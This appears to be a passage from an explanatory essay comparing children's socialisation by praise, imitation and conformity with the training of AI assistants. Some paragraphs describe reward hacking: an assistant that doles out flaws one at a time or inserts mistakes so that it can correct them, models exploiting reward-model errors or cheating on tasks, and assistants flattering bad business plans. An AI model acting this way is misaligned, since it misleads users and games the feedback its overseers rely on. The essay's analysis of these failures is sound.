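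Another 180 people each trained a dog that learned from their feedback over ten simulated days. Some of the dogs maximised reward, while others inferred what the trainer wanted. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the second kind consistently learned to enter the house. The trainers did not reduce their praise when a dog exploited it. Two further experiments with 180 people each, one of which replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy, led to the same conclusion. The learning methods that were better at maximising reward tended to be harder for people to train.

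People reduce their praise somewhat as a learner improves. In one experiment, researchers programmed a dog to improve regardless of the feedback it received. After it had walked to the house perfectly for seven days, its trainers praised it less for the steps along the way, and the total feedback for the six-step loop was no longer clearly above zero.

The simulations also left out anything else the dog might care about, such as effort. If every step subtracts 0.4 points for effort, the loop earns 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 points, while walking to the house still earns 4 − 1.6 = 2.4. Tiredness might therefore keep a real dog from repeating some loops, a possibility that Ho and colleagues leave to future research. The experiments show how people give feedback to simulated learners, not how real children or dogs learn from it.

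Other research suggests that people use feedback to send messages. *Punishment* reports that people expect a punishment that communicates disapproval without making the offender worse off to work as well as one that does make them worse off. Ho and colleagues describe earlier studies in which praise had opposite effects depending on whether learners believed that the teacher already knew their ability. When they believed this, they took praise badly and criticism well. Context can similarly change what a model learns from a reward, as Anthropic found when it told a model that cheating was acceptable.

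An assistant risks getting into a loop mainly in long tasks, because a single reply gives it no chance to return to an earlier point and collect the same reward again. Suppose a user thanks the assistant each time it finds a flaw in a business plan. The thanks indicate that finding flaws is useful, but an assistant trained to maximise thanks over the whole conversation might mention one flaw at a time, or add mistakes to its revisions so that it could correct them later.

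Standard training on human judgments combines both ways of using feedback. The reward model uses raters' choices as evidence of what they prefer, as the inferring dog does. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to maximise the reward model's score. If the reward model is wrong about what the raters prefer, the assistant will learn to exploit the error.

### Whom and what do people copy?

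Children often copy more than they need to. Horner and Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and children aged three to four how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, and included steps that did nothing. Both groups copied the useless steps when the box was opaque. With a transparent box, which showed that the steps did nothing, the chimpanzees mostly left them out, but the children kept copying them. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) found that children still copied needless steps even when an adult had told them to avoid anything unnecessary.

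Researchers disagree about why children copy actions that seem to have no purpose. Children may assume that an adult would not do something deliberately without a purpose, or they may want to do things the way other people do them. Either habit is useful in a culture where many worthwhile practices, such as washing hands, have benefits that a child cannot see.

Text prediction produces something similar without either motive. Training penalises prediction errors on every token, whether or not the token served a purpose in the text, so a base model learns people's filler phrases along with their arguments.

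Children are also selective about whom they copy. In an experiment by Haun, Rekers and Tomasello (2012), two-year-olds watched other children drop balls into a box with several openings. Three children used one opening once each, and another child used a different opening three times. The two-year-olds tended to choose the opening that three children had used, although they had seen both used equally often. Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) tested whether prestige influences whom three- and four-year-olds learn from. The children saw bystanders watch one adult for ten seconds and ignore another. The odds of a child then learning from the watched adult were more than twice the odds of learning from the ignored one.

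Copying a majority works well when its members have formed their opinions independently. If three such people are each right 70 per cent of the time, at least two of them are right 78 per cent of the time. If all three copy one person who is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is also right only 70 per cent of the time. Assistants that run on the same model may make the same mistakes, so their agreement can be much weaker evidence than it seems.

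Copying can make a group uniform even if no member gives extra weight to the majority. *Social learning may lead to population level conformity* discusses simulations by Franz and Matthews in which agents chose between two behaviours. The more common behaviour ended up ahead by an average of 8 percentage points when agents learned only from their own rewards, and by 96 points when seeing a behaviour also made them more likely to perform it. Uniformity therefore does not prove that a group's members favour the majority, and researchers need experiments like the one with the box to show that children do.

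Language models can also distinguish between sources. Yao and colleagues' base models, for example, deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. This selectivity affects how a model responds to its context, but it doesn't let the model choose its training data. A child, by contrast, learns less from an adult they ignore.

### Where do human preferences come from?

Many classic theories of socialisation start from reward. In these theories, praise and criticism work much like food and pain. A child shares toys because sharing has brought approval, and may continue when the adult is absent because the child has learned to expect it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulated learner shows that an internal prediction of a caregiver's reward can produce this result. The studies of likes and outrage also support these theories, since approval changed how people behaved.

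The strongest evidence against the view that children simply maximise approval is the way people give it. If the view were right, the feedback that Ho and colleagues observed would often lead children into loops, and adults would have to design rewards much more carefully than they do. Ho and colleagues also cite a review that found surprisingly little evidence of teaching by reward and punishment in other animals, perhaps because an animal often cannot tell what a reward or punishment was for. Children may avoid this problem by working out what an adult wants. Inference would then be part of the explanation, although approval could still motivate children to act on what they infer.

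The account also implies a close likeness between people and language models trained on human approval. Lindström and colleagues compare people to animals that learn from food, not to language models. The likeness would apply only to reward training, because nobody approves or disapproves of what the model writes during pretraining.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, model a person as having something like a language model in the brain. Given a situation and what has happened so far, it produces a likely continuation. They call this predictive pattern completion, and their account does not depend on maximising reward. At a funeral, for instance, a visitor's memories of earlier funerals and of how people talk about them would make quiet condolences a likely continuation and jokes an unlikely one.

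Approval still matters in this theory, because Leibo and colleagues define norms as behaviour that a community's usual patterns of approval and disapproval encourage. A person can learn these patterns as part of the culture, without treating each instance of approval as a reward to maximise. The researchers aim to explain why what counts as appropriate depends so much on context, why it can be arbitrary and why people often conform to it automatically. The theory could also explain why players in the gambling game copied each other without coming to like the colours that accompanied agreement.

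Leibo and colleagues draw the comparison with language models deliberately, arguing that current systems learned common sense by imitating human language. Their example is a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone. Researchers once worried about how to write a reward that covered every such case, but a language model can already identify the phone as probably belonging to someone. This account fits pretraining better than reward training, which became more important for later assistants. Some of those assistants learned to cheat on tasks despite having been trained on so much human text.

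One difficulty with the theory is that people can predict a behaviour without wanting to do it. An employee may know how colleagues will flatter the manager and still say nothing. Leibo and colleagues could answer that staying silent completes another pattern, such as the behaviour of an honest employee. But if every choice completes some pattern, the theory needs a way to predict which one a person will follow. Another difficulty is that hunger and pain influence a baby's behaviour before the baby has learned any culture. Leibo and colleagues ask readers to judge the model by its usefulness and do not claim that it describes what people are really like.

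Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about the safety of brain-like AI, argues that people have innate social drives. On his account, the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the brain's basic rewards, and other parts of the brain learn how to obtain them. One social drive, which he calls approval reward, makes it rewarding for people to believe that others, especially those they admire, think well of them. Imagined approval can have the same effect, so a child may feel proud of sharing toys even when nobody is watching.

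Byrnes sees a fundamental difference between this process and a language model's pretraining, which directly trains the model to produce text like the text it observes. Someone who hears a stranger swear learns to expect swearing from that stranger, but needs a motive to start swearing too. Language models may behave as if they had social drives because they imitate people who do. An AI system that learned mainly from reward would not acquire such drives unless its developers built them in.

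The main objection is that an innate drive for approval is hard to distinguish from a learned one. The people who smile at a baby also bring food and comfort, so the baby could learn to value smiles by association. The studies of likes show that approval motivates adults, but not how it came to do so. The brain circuits that Byrnes proposes are also largely hypothetical.

Byrnes disagrees with Leibo and colleagues about whether observing a pattern is enough to make someone follow it. Children copy needless steps, which seems to support pattern completion, especially when they do so after being told not to. They also prefer adults who receive attention, which fits an approval drive because such a drive would give them more reason to resemble people they admire. Neither result settles the question, because a child could copy needless steps to please an adult, and could learn from their culture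 that people follow those with prestige. All three accounts could be partly right. Innate drives might make approval rewarding, reward might change how often people do something, and cultural patterns might supply most of what they do.

### Likenesses and differences

The table compares a person's socialisation with the training and use of a typical assistant.

| | Person | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
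| Starting point | A newborn has reflexes and drives but little experience of language | Feedback begins after the model has learned from a very large collection of text |
| Who gives feedback | Mostly family, friends, teachers and colleagues | Raters, users, other models and automatic checks, in proportions that developers set |
| Timing | Learning continues throughout life, often straight after an event | Developers usually change the weights in separate stages, and only the context changes in between |
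| Bodily needs | Hunger, pain and tiredness compete with approval | None, although developers can add costs, such as a penalty for long replies |
| Continuing life among the same people | Others remember past behaviour and respond to it for years | Many conversations start afresh, though some services keep notes about a user |
| Choice of teachers | Very limited in infancy, greater with age | Developers choose the training data and the judges |
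| Copies | Each person has one body and one history | Many copies can run with the same weights at once |

Early feedback does different things for a baby and a language model because they start with different abilities. A parent who praises a baby's first words helps build an ability, while a rater who prefers a gentle correction is usually choosing among replies the model can already write. An adult joining a new workplace is a closer parallel, because the adult also arrives with language and settled habits. The parallel is still imperfect, since the adult's habits come from one life and the model's come from text by many people.

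A continuing relationship also lets people develop preferences that apply only to each other. Leibo and colleagues give the example of friends who take turns paying for dinner. Whose turn it is depends on their shared history, so no general norm could determine it. An assistant can follow such an arrangement if its context includes a record of it.

Because an AI assistant runs as many copies, both its mistakes and its corrections spread further than a person's. A human adviser who praises bad business plans misleads only that adviser's clients, and other advisers may have learned to be more critical. An assistant that wrongly praises a plan in 1 per cent of a million conversations does so 10,000 times. Developers can correct all the copies with one update, whereas each human adviser would have to learn the lesson separately. But if the update rewards the wrong thing, no copy will have had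 different training that protects it.
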